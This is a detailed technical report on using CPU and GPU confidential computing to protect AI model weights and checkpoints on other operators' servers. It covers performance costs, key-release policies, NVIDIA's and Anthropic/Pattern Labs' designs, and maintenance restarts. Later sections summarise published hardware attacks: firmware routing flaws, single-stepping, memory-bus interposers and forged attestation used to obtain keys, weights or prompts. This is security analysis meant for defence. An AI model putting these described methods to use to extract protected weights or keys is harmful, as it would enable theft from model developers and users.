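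NVIDIA measured similar losses in its own tests. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance on the B300. Its table covers 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput losses ranged from 1.0 to 7.5 percent, and only two of the combinations reached 98 percent of normal throughput.

Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode. Khan and colleagues measured between 3.5 and about 10 GB per second from the CPU to one GPU in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB per second in ordinary mode. The 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take 14 to 40 seconds to load onto one B200, instead of about 3. Adding CPU threads doesn't help, because each GPU's encrypted connection uses only about one CPU core. Several GPUs can, however, load their shares of the weights in parallel.

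### Training beyond one server

Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so a confidential server with eight of them has 1,464 GB. That is enough for the 1,120 GB of training state for a 70-billion-parameter model, with some room for activations. But eight GPUs would take a very long time to train such a model from scratch, and much larger models don't fit. DeepSeek-V3's 11 TB of training state would need at least eight of these servers.

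Confidential mode slows traffic between servers because network cards can't use GPUDirect RDMA to read GPU memory. Data instead goes from the GPU to the guest's memory, across the network to the other guest's memory, and then to the other GPU. The guest must also encrypt the data before putting it in the network card's shared buffers.

The difference could be large. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs in four servers, fully sharded training makes each server fetch the 105 GB of weights that it doesn't hold, or about 13 GB per GPU. This takes 0.26 seconds with one 400-gigabit network card per GPU, but 1.3 seconds at the 10 GB per second of the encrypted path into a B200. Fully sharded training typically gathers the weights twice in each step and exchanges a similar volume of gradients, so the transfers take about 3.9 seconds per step instead of 0.8. The software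 can overlap some of this with computation, but encrypting the network traffic would add to it. Khan and colleagues' figure of 10 to 13 percent therefore doesn't apply to a training run that spans several servers.

Customers can't build such a cluster on Google Cloud, which doesn't support multi-node workloads on its confidential GPU machines. Each of the two machine types has only one GPU. At 16 bytes per parameter, an H100's 72 GB protected region has room to train a model of up to 4.5 billion parameters, not counting activations. Google also doesn't let customers attach TPUs to confidential VMs.

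### Rack-scale systems

NVIDIA's newest design, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA describes the rack, including the links between these chips, as a single security domain. Even if each GPU had only as much memory as a B200, the rack would have about 13 TB of GPU memory, enough for DeepSeek-V3's training state.

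NVIDIA announced these features in January 2026. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start offering the racks in the second half of the year. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. These providers may not all offer a confidential rack yet.

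In October 2026, NVIDIA also announced support for its existing Grace Blackwell racks and a new option called Confidential Bare Metal, in which the customer rents a whole server and runs its own software without the operator's hypervisor. *英伟达扩展机密计算服务* (Jiemian News, 2026) reports that Google is extending its support to A4X Max machines, which use GB300 racks. The AI company Cohere plans to use the bare-metal option in its Model Vault service.

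The bare-metal option may suit Grace Blackwell because its Grace CPU appears to lack an equivalent of TDX or SEV-SNP. According to a reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, NVIDIA fixed the design of Grace before Arm finished its standard for confidential VMs. Without a hypervisor, the operator can't use live migration or memory snapshots to copy the weights, but the customer still has to check the firmware and any management hardware that the operator controls.

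| System | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight H100s or H200s with Protected PCIe | Supported, with NVLink in plaintext |
| Eight B200s with encrypted NVLink | Supported |
| Eight B300s with encrypted NVLink | NVIDIA has published benchmarks and added support to its container software |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Announced in October; Google's October list of confidential machines doesn't include A4X Max |
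| Vera Rubin NVL72 | In production, but not on NVIDIA's list of platforms for confidential containers |
| Google's TPUs | Not available with confidential VMs |

Large training runs need many racks. NVIDIA is working with the company Noetra on a data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 380 racks of this kind. NVLink encryption protects the traffic inside each rack, but not the traffic between racks, which travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet.

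Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA says its DOCA networking software can encrypt that traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. As with encrypted migration traffic, the encryption doesn't keep out an operator who administers the network card and its keys.

A newer standard called TDISP would let a confidential VM check a GPU and a network card and then give both direct access to its private memory. According to Khan and colleagues, GPUDirect RDMA could then work inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers weren't yet available for their system. Microsoft demonstrated a network card with such access in November, which suggests that network card support is close, but a training cluster would also need GPUs that support such access.

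### Training checkpoints

For the 70-billion-parameter model, a full training checkpoint holds the 32-bit master weights and Adam's two averages, 840 GB in all. A program that saved one every hour for 30 days would write about 600 TB, although most programs delete older checkpoints. Each full checkpoint contains a working copy of the model at that time.

In the four-server example, each server writes its own 210 GB share of the checkpoint, usually to the same storage system, so a storage administrator could copy the whole model.

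Confidential GPU mode doesn't protect checkpoints written to storage. The host can read them in the shared buffers they pass through unless the guest encrypts them first. Encryption by the operator's storage service happens too late to prevent this.

Encrypting inside the guest takes little time. Khan and colleagues found that one core of their server's processor could encrypt up to 13.9 GB per second, so eight cores could encrypt a server's 210 GB in about two seconds. Software support for this is improving. Red Hat now offers encrypted storage volumes that keep a confidential container's data after the container stops.

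Managing the key is harder. It can't exist only in the memory of one confidential VM, since the run may have to resume on different servers after a failure. NVIDIA recommends a key server that releases a model's key only after attestation, and the same arrangement works for checkpoints if the customer runs the key server somewhere the operator can't control. An operator that runs the key server or keeps a backup of the key can decrypt every checkpoint it has stored.

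Other programs also need the checkpoints, either to test the model's progress or to convert the weights to the format used for inference. If the customer gives the key to an ordinary VM for one of these jobs, that VM's host can copy the key and decrypt every checkpoint encrypted with it. Using a separate key for each checkpoint limits the exposure to the checkpoints that job needs.

As with an encrypted disk, the operator can also return an older checkpoint, which is genuine and so passes any integrity check. The program would then repeat work or resume from a version the owner had rejected. To detect this, the customer has to keep the latest checkpoint's hash somewhere the operator can't change it.

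## Serving protected weights through host maintenance

Every host eventually needs new firmware or a patched hypervisor, but the operator can't live-migrate a confidential guest with a GPU to another server during the update. The operator has to shut the guest down, which erases the decrypted weights, and then start a new guest that requests the key from the key server again. The safety of the weights therefore depends on the key server's rules for releasing the key.

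### NVIDIA's reference design

In 2026, NVIDIA published a reference design for running a secret model on someone else's servers. Its *Introduction* presents the design as an alternative to two common arrangements, in which either an enterprise sends its data to the developer's API or the developer hands over its weights. In NVIDIA's design, the developer owns the weights and builds the guest, as the customer did in earlier sections, and the enterprise or a company it hires is the operator.

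NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps:

1. The developer builds and signs a guest image, encrypts the weights, and gives a key server the model key and a release policy. The policy lists the hardware, firmware and guest software that may receive the key.
2. The operator puts the GPU in confidential mode and starts the image in a confidential VM.
3. A verifier sends the guest a nonce, a random number for one use. The guest returns signed evidence about the CPU, the GPU and its own software, tied to that nonce so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
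4. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware or guest code, disabled security features and a GPU in the wrong state.
5. The key server confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key over a secure channel.
6. The guest decrypts the weights in its private memory, loads them into the GPU and starts accepting requests.

The guest image is "measured", meaning the attestation evidence includes hashes of its software. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image contains the inference server and the few programs needed to start it, and nobody can log in remotely. A change to the kernel, a driver or the inference server changes the hashes, so the key server withholds the key until someone approves the new version.

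NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that people with privileged access to the host, storage or network can't see the weights or the key "through normal platform control". This covers attempts by an administrator to read guest memory or attach a standard debugging tool. The design doesn't cover physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing), flaws in the inference software, a malicious guest image or a compromised administrator of the key server. The operator can still switch the guest off.

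Some of these exclusions are serious when the enterprise itself is the adversary. The servers may be in its own building, and its staff can look for a flaw in the inference software by sending the model any input they like.

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a test on Dell servers, each with AMD SEV-SNP and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, using key and attestation services from the security company Fortanix. Each guest had one GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*. Each GPU has about 96 GB of memory, which is enough for the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits each (70 GB) but not at 16 bits (140 GB). NVIDIA also lists support for larger systems, including the B200. The design covers inference, not training, according to NVIDIA's *Scope*.

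### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs paper

A year earlier, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), described a more general design. The design has three components: the service that runs the model, the procedure that encrypts the model beforehand, and the environment where engineers write and build the protected software.

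The paper requires the program that loads the weights to work with any model and to contain none of the developer's secrets, because the operator can take the image apart. The program must also use the decrypted weights only for inference. The developer and the operator must both be able to read its source code and confirm that the finished program matches it, for example by each compiling the code and comparing the results. An operator that built the program alone could add a function that sends out the weights.

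NVIDIA asks for less openness. The parties agree on signed images, permitted network connections and logging rules, and review each other's source code only if they want more assurance. The reduced openness makes little difference to the safety of the weights, since the developer builds the image. The enterprise takes the greater risk, because its data passes through software it may not be able to inspect.

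The two designs also differ on where to put the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

| Key server | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud operator's key service | Often has built-in support for attestation | The operator, or an intruder in the developer's cloud account, could change the policy and decrypt the weights |
| A machine the developer controls | The operator can't edit the policy | The developer has to secure the server and check attestation correctly |
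| Inside the confidential VM | The key never leaves protected memory | The key may not survive a restart |

According to the paper, guidelines from the research organisation RAND effectively require the third option for models that the most capable states might try to steal. But some confidential VMs have no secure permanent storage, so the key can exist only in the memory of a guest that must keep running. To patch that guest's host, the developer would first have to pass the key to another protected guest.

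NVIDIA's procedure puts the keys in an on-premises key server, apparently at the enterprise. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone other than the developer who controls this server could decrypt the weights if the server is protected only by software policies. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, would reduce the risk. NVIDIA's design allows for one, but someone who can change the policy for releasing keys may still be able to obtain the key.

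The paper covers the weights only during inference. It leaves out training, fine-tuning and the links between GPUs, and notes that an insecure backup could undo all the protection. It also states that its list of threats is not a full security review.

### Whether frontier developers use it

At least one frontier developer has begun to protect its weights in this way on other companies' servers. In May 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of Google's Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. The model runs on Google Distributed Cloud, which lets companies run Google's cloud services in their own data centres. Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* identifies the model as Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller, cheaper model.

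NVIDIA said at the same time that the developer SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to Dell's servers with the same protection. By December, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* stated that Dell and SpaceXAI "use" the technology to protect proprietary weights. It did not name the models or give the number of servers.

These accounts come from companies that sell the systems, and they concern copies of models for enterprises. They aren't evidence that any developer protects the servers behind its own public service this way. Anthropic's paper describes a design, which Irregular presented as research toward future systems without reporting a deployment.

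### Maintenance by restart

Suppose the operator needs to install new firmware and a patched hypervisor on a host that is serving a model. Without live migration, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. The operator tells the developer which versions it will install. The developer checks them and adds their measurements to the release policy.
2. The load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, stops sending new ones to this guest. The guest finishes the requests it has already accepted.
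3. The guest shuts down. Its private memory becomes unreadable, and a GPU reset erases the weights there.
4. The operator installs the updates, reboots the host and puts the GPU back in confidential mode.
5. The operator starts a new guest from the approved image.
6. The new guest passes attestation and receives the key.
7. The guest loads the weights and passes a health check, and the load balancer starts sending it requests again.

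NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires the approval in step 1 before an updated host can receive production keys. If the developer hasn't given that approval, the guest starts but can't decrypt the model. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows the operator to relaunch or replace a guest in an emergency, but this doesn't give the operator the key or a way to log in.

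The key server must also be running. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a guest that can't reach it must stop with an error. An outage during maintenance would therefore keep the restarted guests offline, while guests that had already loaded their weights could continue.

Resetting the guest still requires these steps. In a design Red Hat describes for KVM, the hypervisor treats a confidential VM as a new guest after a reset and initialises it again.

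For the developer, a restart has one advantage over live migration. A restarted guest has to pass a new check on the updated host, whereas under TDX a migrated guest arrives with the disk key already in its memory. But a restart also erases everything else in the guest's memory, including the stored results that let the model continue a long conversation without reprocessing it from the beginning.

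NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* leaves the operator to write the software that coordinates such restarts across many servers. Ordinary container management tools already do much of this coordination, but NVIDIA's design uses whole virtual machines.

### How long a restart takes

Loading the weights means reading them from storage and copying them to the GPU. The example below uses 140 GB of weights, one B200 GPU and a transfer speed to the GPU of 10 GB per second in confidential mode, near the top of the range that Khan and colleagues measured. Network storage delivers 1.25 GB per second over a 10-gigabit connection, and the local drive 7 GB per second.

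| Stage | Network storage | Local drive |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights from storage | 112 s | 20 s |
| Copy them to the GPU, ordinary mode | 3 s | 3 s |
| Copy them to the GPU, confidential mode | 14 s | 14 s |
| Total, ordinary mode | 115 s | 23 s |
| Total, confidential mode | 126 s | 34 s |

Confidential mode adds 11 seconds in both cases, an increase of about 10 percent with network storage and nearly 50 percent with the local drive. If the software copies one part of the model to the GPU while it reads the next, the slower stage largely determines the total. The restart then takes about 112 seconds with network storage and 20 seconds with the local drive, in either mode.

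Transfer speed also depends on the software. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports speeds on a B300 of 4 to 11 GB per second with pinned memory, the usual fast method, but 15 GB per second with ordinary memory. The 140 GB would take 35 seconds at the lowest speed and about 9 at the highest.

Storage matters even more with a larger model, because several GPUs can load their shares in parallel while all the data comes from the same storage. A terabyte of weights would take more than 13 minutes to arrive over the 10-gigabit connection. The encrypted transfer to eight GPUs, each receiving 125 GB at 10 GB per second, would take 12.5 seconds.

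Loading is also a small part of the maintenance event. Suppose the guest needs 80 seconds to finish its requests, the update and reboot take 15 minutes, and starting and checking the new guest takes 2 minutes. With 126 seconds for loading, the server is out of service for a little over 20 minutes, and confidential mode accounts for less than 1 percent of that time.

Users needn't notice the interruption if other servers can take the requests. An operator with ten such servers could update them one at a time in about three and a half hours, losing a tenth of its capacity throughout. A spare server would prevent that loss.

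### The same event in a training run

A training run can't send its work to other servers in this way. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs in four servers, all four have to stop when one does.

Before planned maintenance, each server would save its 210 GB share of the training checkpoint to encrypted storage. At 1.25 GB per second per server, this takes 168 seconds, and reading it back takes the same time. The encrypted copy to the GPUs adds only about 3 seconds, because each GPU needs 26 GB. If the operator updates all four servers together, with the same 15 minutes for the update and 2 minutes for the new guests, the run stops for nearly 23 minutes, which wastes about 12 GPU-hours.

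If the operator updated the servers one after another, the run would stop four times. A spare server that had already passed attestation could reduce each stop to about 6 minutes, enough time to save and reload the checkpoint.

An unexpected failure wastes more time. If a run saves a checkpoint every hour, a failure loses half an hour of work on average, or 16 GPU-hours, on top of the restart time. Attestation can also delay the entire run. If the developer has approved the new firmware for three servers but the fourth has a different version, the fourth gets no key and training can't resume without a replacement server.

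### Leaks from inside the guest

The host can't read the guest's private memory, but software inside the guest can still write the weights somewhere the host can read. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, which documents its FLARE software for training a model across several organisations, makes this point. It calls a confidential VM alone "insufficient to protect model IP" and adds controls on the network, storage and access.

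Crash dumps are the most direct route to the weights. NVIDIA's acceptance tests include an attempt to dump the guest's memory from the host, which must not expose the model or its key. That test doesn't cover dumps the guest writes, so the developer has to disable or encrypt those in the measured image. NVIDIA's validated configuration keeps temporary model files in memory, so they disappear when the guest stops.

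Logs are too small to hold a whole model, but they could expose the key that decrypts its weights, for example if a start-up script records all its settings for debugging. In NVIDIA's design, the developer is responsible for keeping secrets out of the logs and the operator decides whether to collect the logs, so a key logged by mistake could go straight to the operator, who shouldn't have it.

A remote debugging tool can read everything in the program it attaches to, including the weights. Engineers may want to keep one available to diagnose faults that appear only in production. NVIDIA's validated guest has no remote login or administrator shell, so engineers have to rely on health data and reproduce faults elsewhere.

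Saved files also need protection. In FLARE's confidential VM, the drives for user settings and user data aren't encrypted, according to NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide*. FLARE writes training checkpoints to an encrypted workspace by default, but a user can choose another location and could mistakenly put a complete copy of the weights on a drive the host can read. The host might also be able to change files on the unencrypted drives, so the guest should check a signature before running any script from them.

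Finally, an intruder who gets into the guest needs a way to send the weights out. NVIDIA's configuration allows outgoing connections only to approved services. If the operator's network equipment enforces this rule, a dishonest operator can remove it. The developer should therefore include a firewall in the measured image as well.

### What a lax key-release policy lets in

Attestation describes a machine accurately, but the policy decides whether that machine is good enough. A host can exploit any condition that the policy leaves out:

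| If the policy doesn't | The key can go to | The host could then |
|---|---|---|
| Reject debug mode | A guest that the host can debug | Read its private memory |
| Reject migration, or check who controls it | A guest that the host can move | Move it to a server with a known flaw |
| Require recent firmware | A genuine but outdated machine | Exploit flaws that the manufacturer has fixed |
| Reject old guest images | A guest with a known software flaw | Break into the guest |
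| Require a GPU in full confidential mode | A guest with an ordinary GPU | Read the weights in HBM |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call using an old image a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. An enclave is a protected environment such as a confidential VM. For example, version 12 of the guest image might have a flaw, fixed in version 13, that lets a specially written request take control of the inference server. The operator could start a saved copy of version 12 on fully patched hardware, and its attestation report would be genuine. If version 12 were still on the approved list, the key server would send the key, and the operator could use the flaw to copy the weights.

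Maintenance makes this mistake more likely. During a gradual update, the policy has to accept both the old and the new version, or some servers can't restart. NVIDIA also advises developers to preserve the old measurements so they can return to the previous image if the new one fails. The developer can keep them on file, but should remove them from the active policy once the update is complete, especially if the old version has a security flaw.

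A stricter policy affects only future requests for the key. A running guest already has the weights in its memory, so an operator that wants to keep exploiting a flaw can postpone the restart. NVIDIA's tests of a disabled key confirm that decryption fails when the guest starts. To remove access sooner, the developer would need the guest to check regularly whether it still has permission and erase the weights if it doesn't. The measured software would have to control both when the guest checks and whether it erases the weights.

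The developer also has to control who can change the policy, since anyone who can change it can get access to the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key, and for especially dangerous models they suggest keeping the key server offline until a guest needs it. This works well for planned maintenance because the developer knows when to expect requests. But after an unexpected failure, someone would have to bring the key server online before the model could restart.

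### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE proposed an open standard for such policies, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a key exchange much like NVIDIA's, in which a guest gets the key only if its attestation evidence meets the developer's conditions. A common format could let a developer use the same conditions with several operators.

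The public demonstration runs the key server and the guest in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it doesn't test any of the hardware. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the GPU's cryptographic verification. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud.

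Even on real hardware, the key server can't determine whether a valid signature came from a genuine chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and cites published research on physical attacks.

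## Attacks by a host on confidential memory

A confidential VM is meant to protect its secrets even from a malicious host. Researchers have recovered such secrets by exploiting flaws in the processor's firmware, by watching how a VM uses memory, and by attaching devices to the server's memory modules.

| Attack | Access the host needs | Product | What researchers obtained | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
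| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | AMD SEV-SNP | Any private memory, forged attestation | Yes |
| TDXdown | Hypervisor | Intel TDX modules before 1.5.06 | Signing keys | For one of its two techniques |
| TDXploit | Hypervisor | TDX module 1.5.06 | An encryption key and password secrets | Unclear |
| TDXRay | Hypervisor | TDX on three generations of Xeon | An encryption key and users' prompts | None announced |
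| Battering RAM | Physical access and host software | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory | None |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and the host's kernel | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Attestation and signing keys | None |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

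### A firmware flaw in SEV-SNP

Inside an AMD server processor, the Infinity Fabric network carries data between the cores, the memory and other devices. The server's start-up firmware sets some of the routes. SEV-SNP is designed not to rely on that firmware, because the operator can replace it, so AMD's security processor should check the settings before turning on SEV-SNP. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *FABRICKED* that the security processor never checked whether the firmware had locked those settings (CVE-2025-54510).

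A dishonest host could leave the routes unlocked and divert the security processor's first writes away from the reverse map table, which records who owns each page of memory. The table then kept the contents the host had put there, and the host could still edit it.

Schlüter and colleagues used this access to switch on debugging in a guest that had already passed attestation. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, but the guest couldn't notice the failures, and the attack took 1.59 milliseconds on average. The host could then have any of the guest's memory decrypted. CVE-2025-30513 in TDX similarly let the debug setting change after the customer had checked it. In a second attack, the researchers made an altered guest produce the original's attestation report, so a customer's key server would have sent the disk key to a guest running the host's own code.

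The attack requires no physical access in principle, but it does require a motherboard that accepts modified firmware. Many boards accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which could stop an intruder who has taken over the host's software. This restriction wouldn't stop an operator that designs its own boards, as large cloud companies often do.

The researchers tested only a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest generation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", yet it lists fixes for every server series from the EPYC 7003 to the 9005, including two older generations. AMD released these fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and disclosed the flaw in April 2026. A key server can require the fixed version because the attestation report shows which version is in use.

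AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10, with a high impact on data integrity but none on confidentiality. That is hard to reconcile with an attack that lets the host read a guest's entire memory.

The same group has since broken SEV-SNP through another part of the Infinity Fabric. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor write values chosen by the host. According to *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, the network has too many interacting parts to test or verify exhaustively. More flaws of this kind are therefore likely, and patches protect a machine only against those AMD knows about.

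### Timing and access patterns

A host can also learn secrets without reading any protected memory. It controls when a guest runs, and the two share the processor's caches. If the host interrupts the guest after every instruction, a technique called single-stepping, it can follow the path a program takes. When that path depends on a secret, the host can work out part of the secret.

The TDX module has a defence against this. If a guest has run for a suspiciously short time before an interrupt, the module lets it execute a random number of additional instructions, up to 32, before returning control to the host. In *TDXdown*, Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024) defeated this defence by distorting the module's measurement of elapsed time. They also found that the defence leaves traces in the cache from which a host can count the guest's instructions, a technique they call StumbleStepping. With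 the two techniques, they recovered signing keys from wolfSSL and OpenSSL, two common encryption libraries.

Intel's *TDXDown* (2024) rates the single-stepping flaw 2.5 out of 10 and announces a fix in version 1.5.06 of the module. Intel ruled StumbleStepping out of scope and pointed out that the libraries had their own weaknesses. It expects programmers to write code whose steps and memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

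In August 2025, less than a year after the fix, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues defeated it in *TDXploit*. They used a confidential VM of their own to work out the improved defence's internal state and predict its behaviour. They could then single-step a guest with more than 99.99 percent accuracy, which is better than with no defence at all. They also found a way to see which parts of its memory a guest had just used, and recovered an AES encryption key after watching 8,986 encryptions. AES is the usual cipher for disks, but they attacked an older kind of AES program that looks values up in tables instead of using the processor's built-in instructions.

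That same month, Intel (2025) disclosed that some TDX firmware seeded its random-number generator with a predictable value, and released updates. This may be why the defence was predictable, but nobody has confirmed the link. Better random numbers wouldn't hide the guest's cache use in any case.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used similar leaks to reconstruct what users typed into a language model. Before a model can process text, a program on the CPU splits it into tokens and looks up each one's number in a table. The researchers watched which table entries the program visited. The reconstructed prompts were on average 91.5 percent similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3. Intel responded in a document also titled *TDXRay* (2026) that guest software can prevent the leak, and announced no patch. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a tokenizer that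 visits memory in the same pattern whatever the text, with an acceptable loss of speed.

### Devices on the memory bus

A device attached to the memory modules can read a confidential VM's memory only as ciphertext. But Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a secret can take only a few values at some point in a calculation, an attacker can record the ciphertext for each value and recognise it later.

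Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect as much as a terabyte.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited the weakness with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They also had to modify the host's kernel so that the target data would be stored in the module they were monitoring. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of the attack as a "three-minute attack".

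Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that a fully updated Intel server uses to certify its attestation reports. They also extracted signing keys that OpenSSL was using in a confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 server. Zen 5 has a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it can't hide it from a device on the bus.

TEE.fail extends WireTap, an earlier attack on servers with DDR4 memory by researchers at the same universities. A separate team that included KU Leuven built Battering RAM, also for DDR4. Its interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, and behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. The attacker then flips a switch, and the device redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents, under both SGX and SEV-SNP.

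Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix these problems. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6, but classes it as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which covers Battering RAM, give the same reason for offering no mitigation. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

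### Small secrets and bulk weights

Of these attacks, Fabricked offers the clearest way to copy a whole model from host memory. Copying 140 GB of weights this way might still take most of a day, because AMD's security processor decrypts them slowly.

Single-stepping is impractical for stealing a model's weights. A program that reads 140 GB of weights 64 bytes at a time needs about 2.2 billion reads. At TDXploit's rate of one instruction every 3.7 milliseconds, stepping through those reads alone would take 94 days and would reveal the addresses of the weights but not their values.

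A passive device on the bus is only slightly more effective. Intel servers need at least eight memory modules, with two channels each, to enable TDX, and the TEE.fail equipment can monitor only one channel at a time. The dictionary method also needs data with few possible values. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, or eight 16-bit weights. Even if each weight had only 1,000 plausible values, there would be 10^24 combinations for every block, and the attacker would need a new dictionary for every address.

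Schlüter and colleagues cite HyperTheft, an earlier side-channel attack in which researchers extracted a neural network's weights by exploiting the ciphertext that a host can see under SEV-SNP. TDX and the ciphertext-hiding feature on Zen 5 prevent host software from reading that ciphertext.

A host rarely needs to copy the weights out of memory, because the disk key also gives it access to them. The operator already has the encrypted files and can decrypt them on any computer, in file order and at full speed, without interrupting the guest.

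A stolen attestation key can be even more valuable, because its holder doesn't have to attack a protected guest. The thief starts an ordinary machine, uses the key to sign a report that describes it as a confidential VM with approved software, and requests the disk key from the customer's key server. The server verifies the signature and sends the disk key.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this sequence. With an Intel key extracted from one machine, they could sign false attestation reports on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model application with no hardware protection, by presenting a confidential-mode report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. Requiring reports from both the CPU and the GPU doesn't help if the CPU's report is false and nothing else ties the GPU to that machine.

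One stolen key can also expose many servers. Chuang and colleagues attacked a single machine in Secret Network, a blockchain system, and got the master key that every participating machine holds. A developer that encrypts a model once and gives the same key to a hundred servers takes a similar risk. Giving each server its own key would limit the damage only if the servers held different data, but each one holds the whole model.

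Attackers may not need physical access to steal an attestation key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan (7003 series) processors that extracts the secret seed from which each chip derives the keys that sign its attestation reports. AMD ties these keys to firmware versions, so an attacker with the seed can sign reports that make an outdated machine appear fully patched. A key server therefore gains no protection from this attack by requiring the latest firmware version.

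### The dispute over physical attacks

Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) points out that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. Intel and AMD rely on the data centre's physical security to keep strangers away from the servers. This is reasonable when the adversary is another customer, a remote intruder or a thief who obtains a backup, but not when it is the operator, who owns the data centre and employs the guards.

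How much this matters depends on who the operator is. At a large cloud company, a rogue administrator would usually need access both to the locked hall, to fit the device, and to the host's software, to change its kernel. The company can give these to different people and record every visit, so that no single employee can easily carry out the attack, but the customer still depends on the company to enforce these controls. They would offer no protection if the company itself were dishonest or a government compelled it to help.

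An enterprise that hosts a developer's secret model in its own building is in a much stronger position to attack. Its staff can open the server, replace the kernel and take as long as they like without anyone outside noticing. NVIDIA's reference design for this arrangement excludes physical attacks from its threat model, so an enterprise willing to spend $1,000 and put in some engineering time can bypass it with a known method.

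Chuang and colleagues suggest checking where a machine is, or accepting only individual processors known to be in secure buildings. Several blockchain projects are adopting these checks. They would stop a thief who buys a used server, extracts its key and poses as a cloud data centre, but not the operator of an approved building, whose processors are already approved.

Vendors don't promise to protect against physical attacks, but they sometimes do so anyway. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside its threat model, but still supplies firmware updates. AMD may have done so because new firmware could fix the flaw, whereas stopping a device on the memory bus requires a new processor design.

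### What carries over to GPU memory

The interposers need a removable module and a slot, so they don't work on HBM, but an attacker who did reach the H100's HBM would find plaintext there. Hopper's NVLink traffic is also unencrypted and is easier to reach. During fully sharded training, that traffic includes the weights.

Attacks on the CPU can still expose the weights in HBM. A host that could read and write the guest's private memory, as Fabricked allows, could use the keys stored there to decrypt the weights as they load, or change the guest's software to copy them back out of HBM. Schlüter and colleagues didn't test this on a GPU server, but the GPU can't detect that the host controls its guest.

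The side channels on the CPU don't expose the contents of HBM, but confidential GPU mode doesn't close them. Hornetz and colleagues note that this mode can't protect prompts, because tokenization finishes on the CPU before the GPU receives any work. In November 2025, they warned several companies that rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

False attestation is just as effective against weights meant for a GPU with protected memory. An attacker who uses a forged report to get the disk key can load the decrypted weights into an ordinary GPU, where the firewall around the genuine GPU's memory does not protect them.
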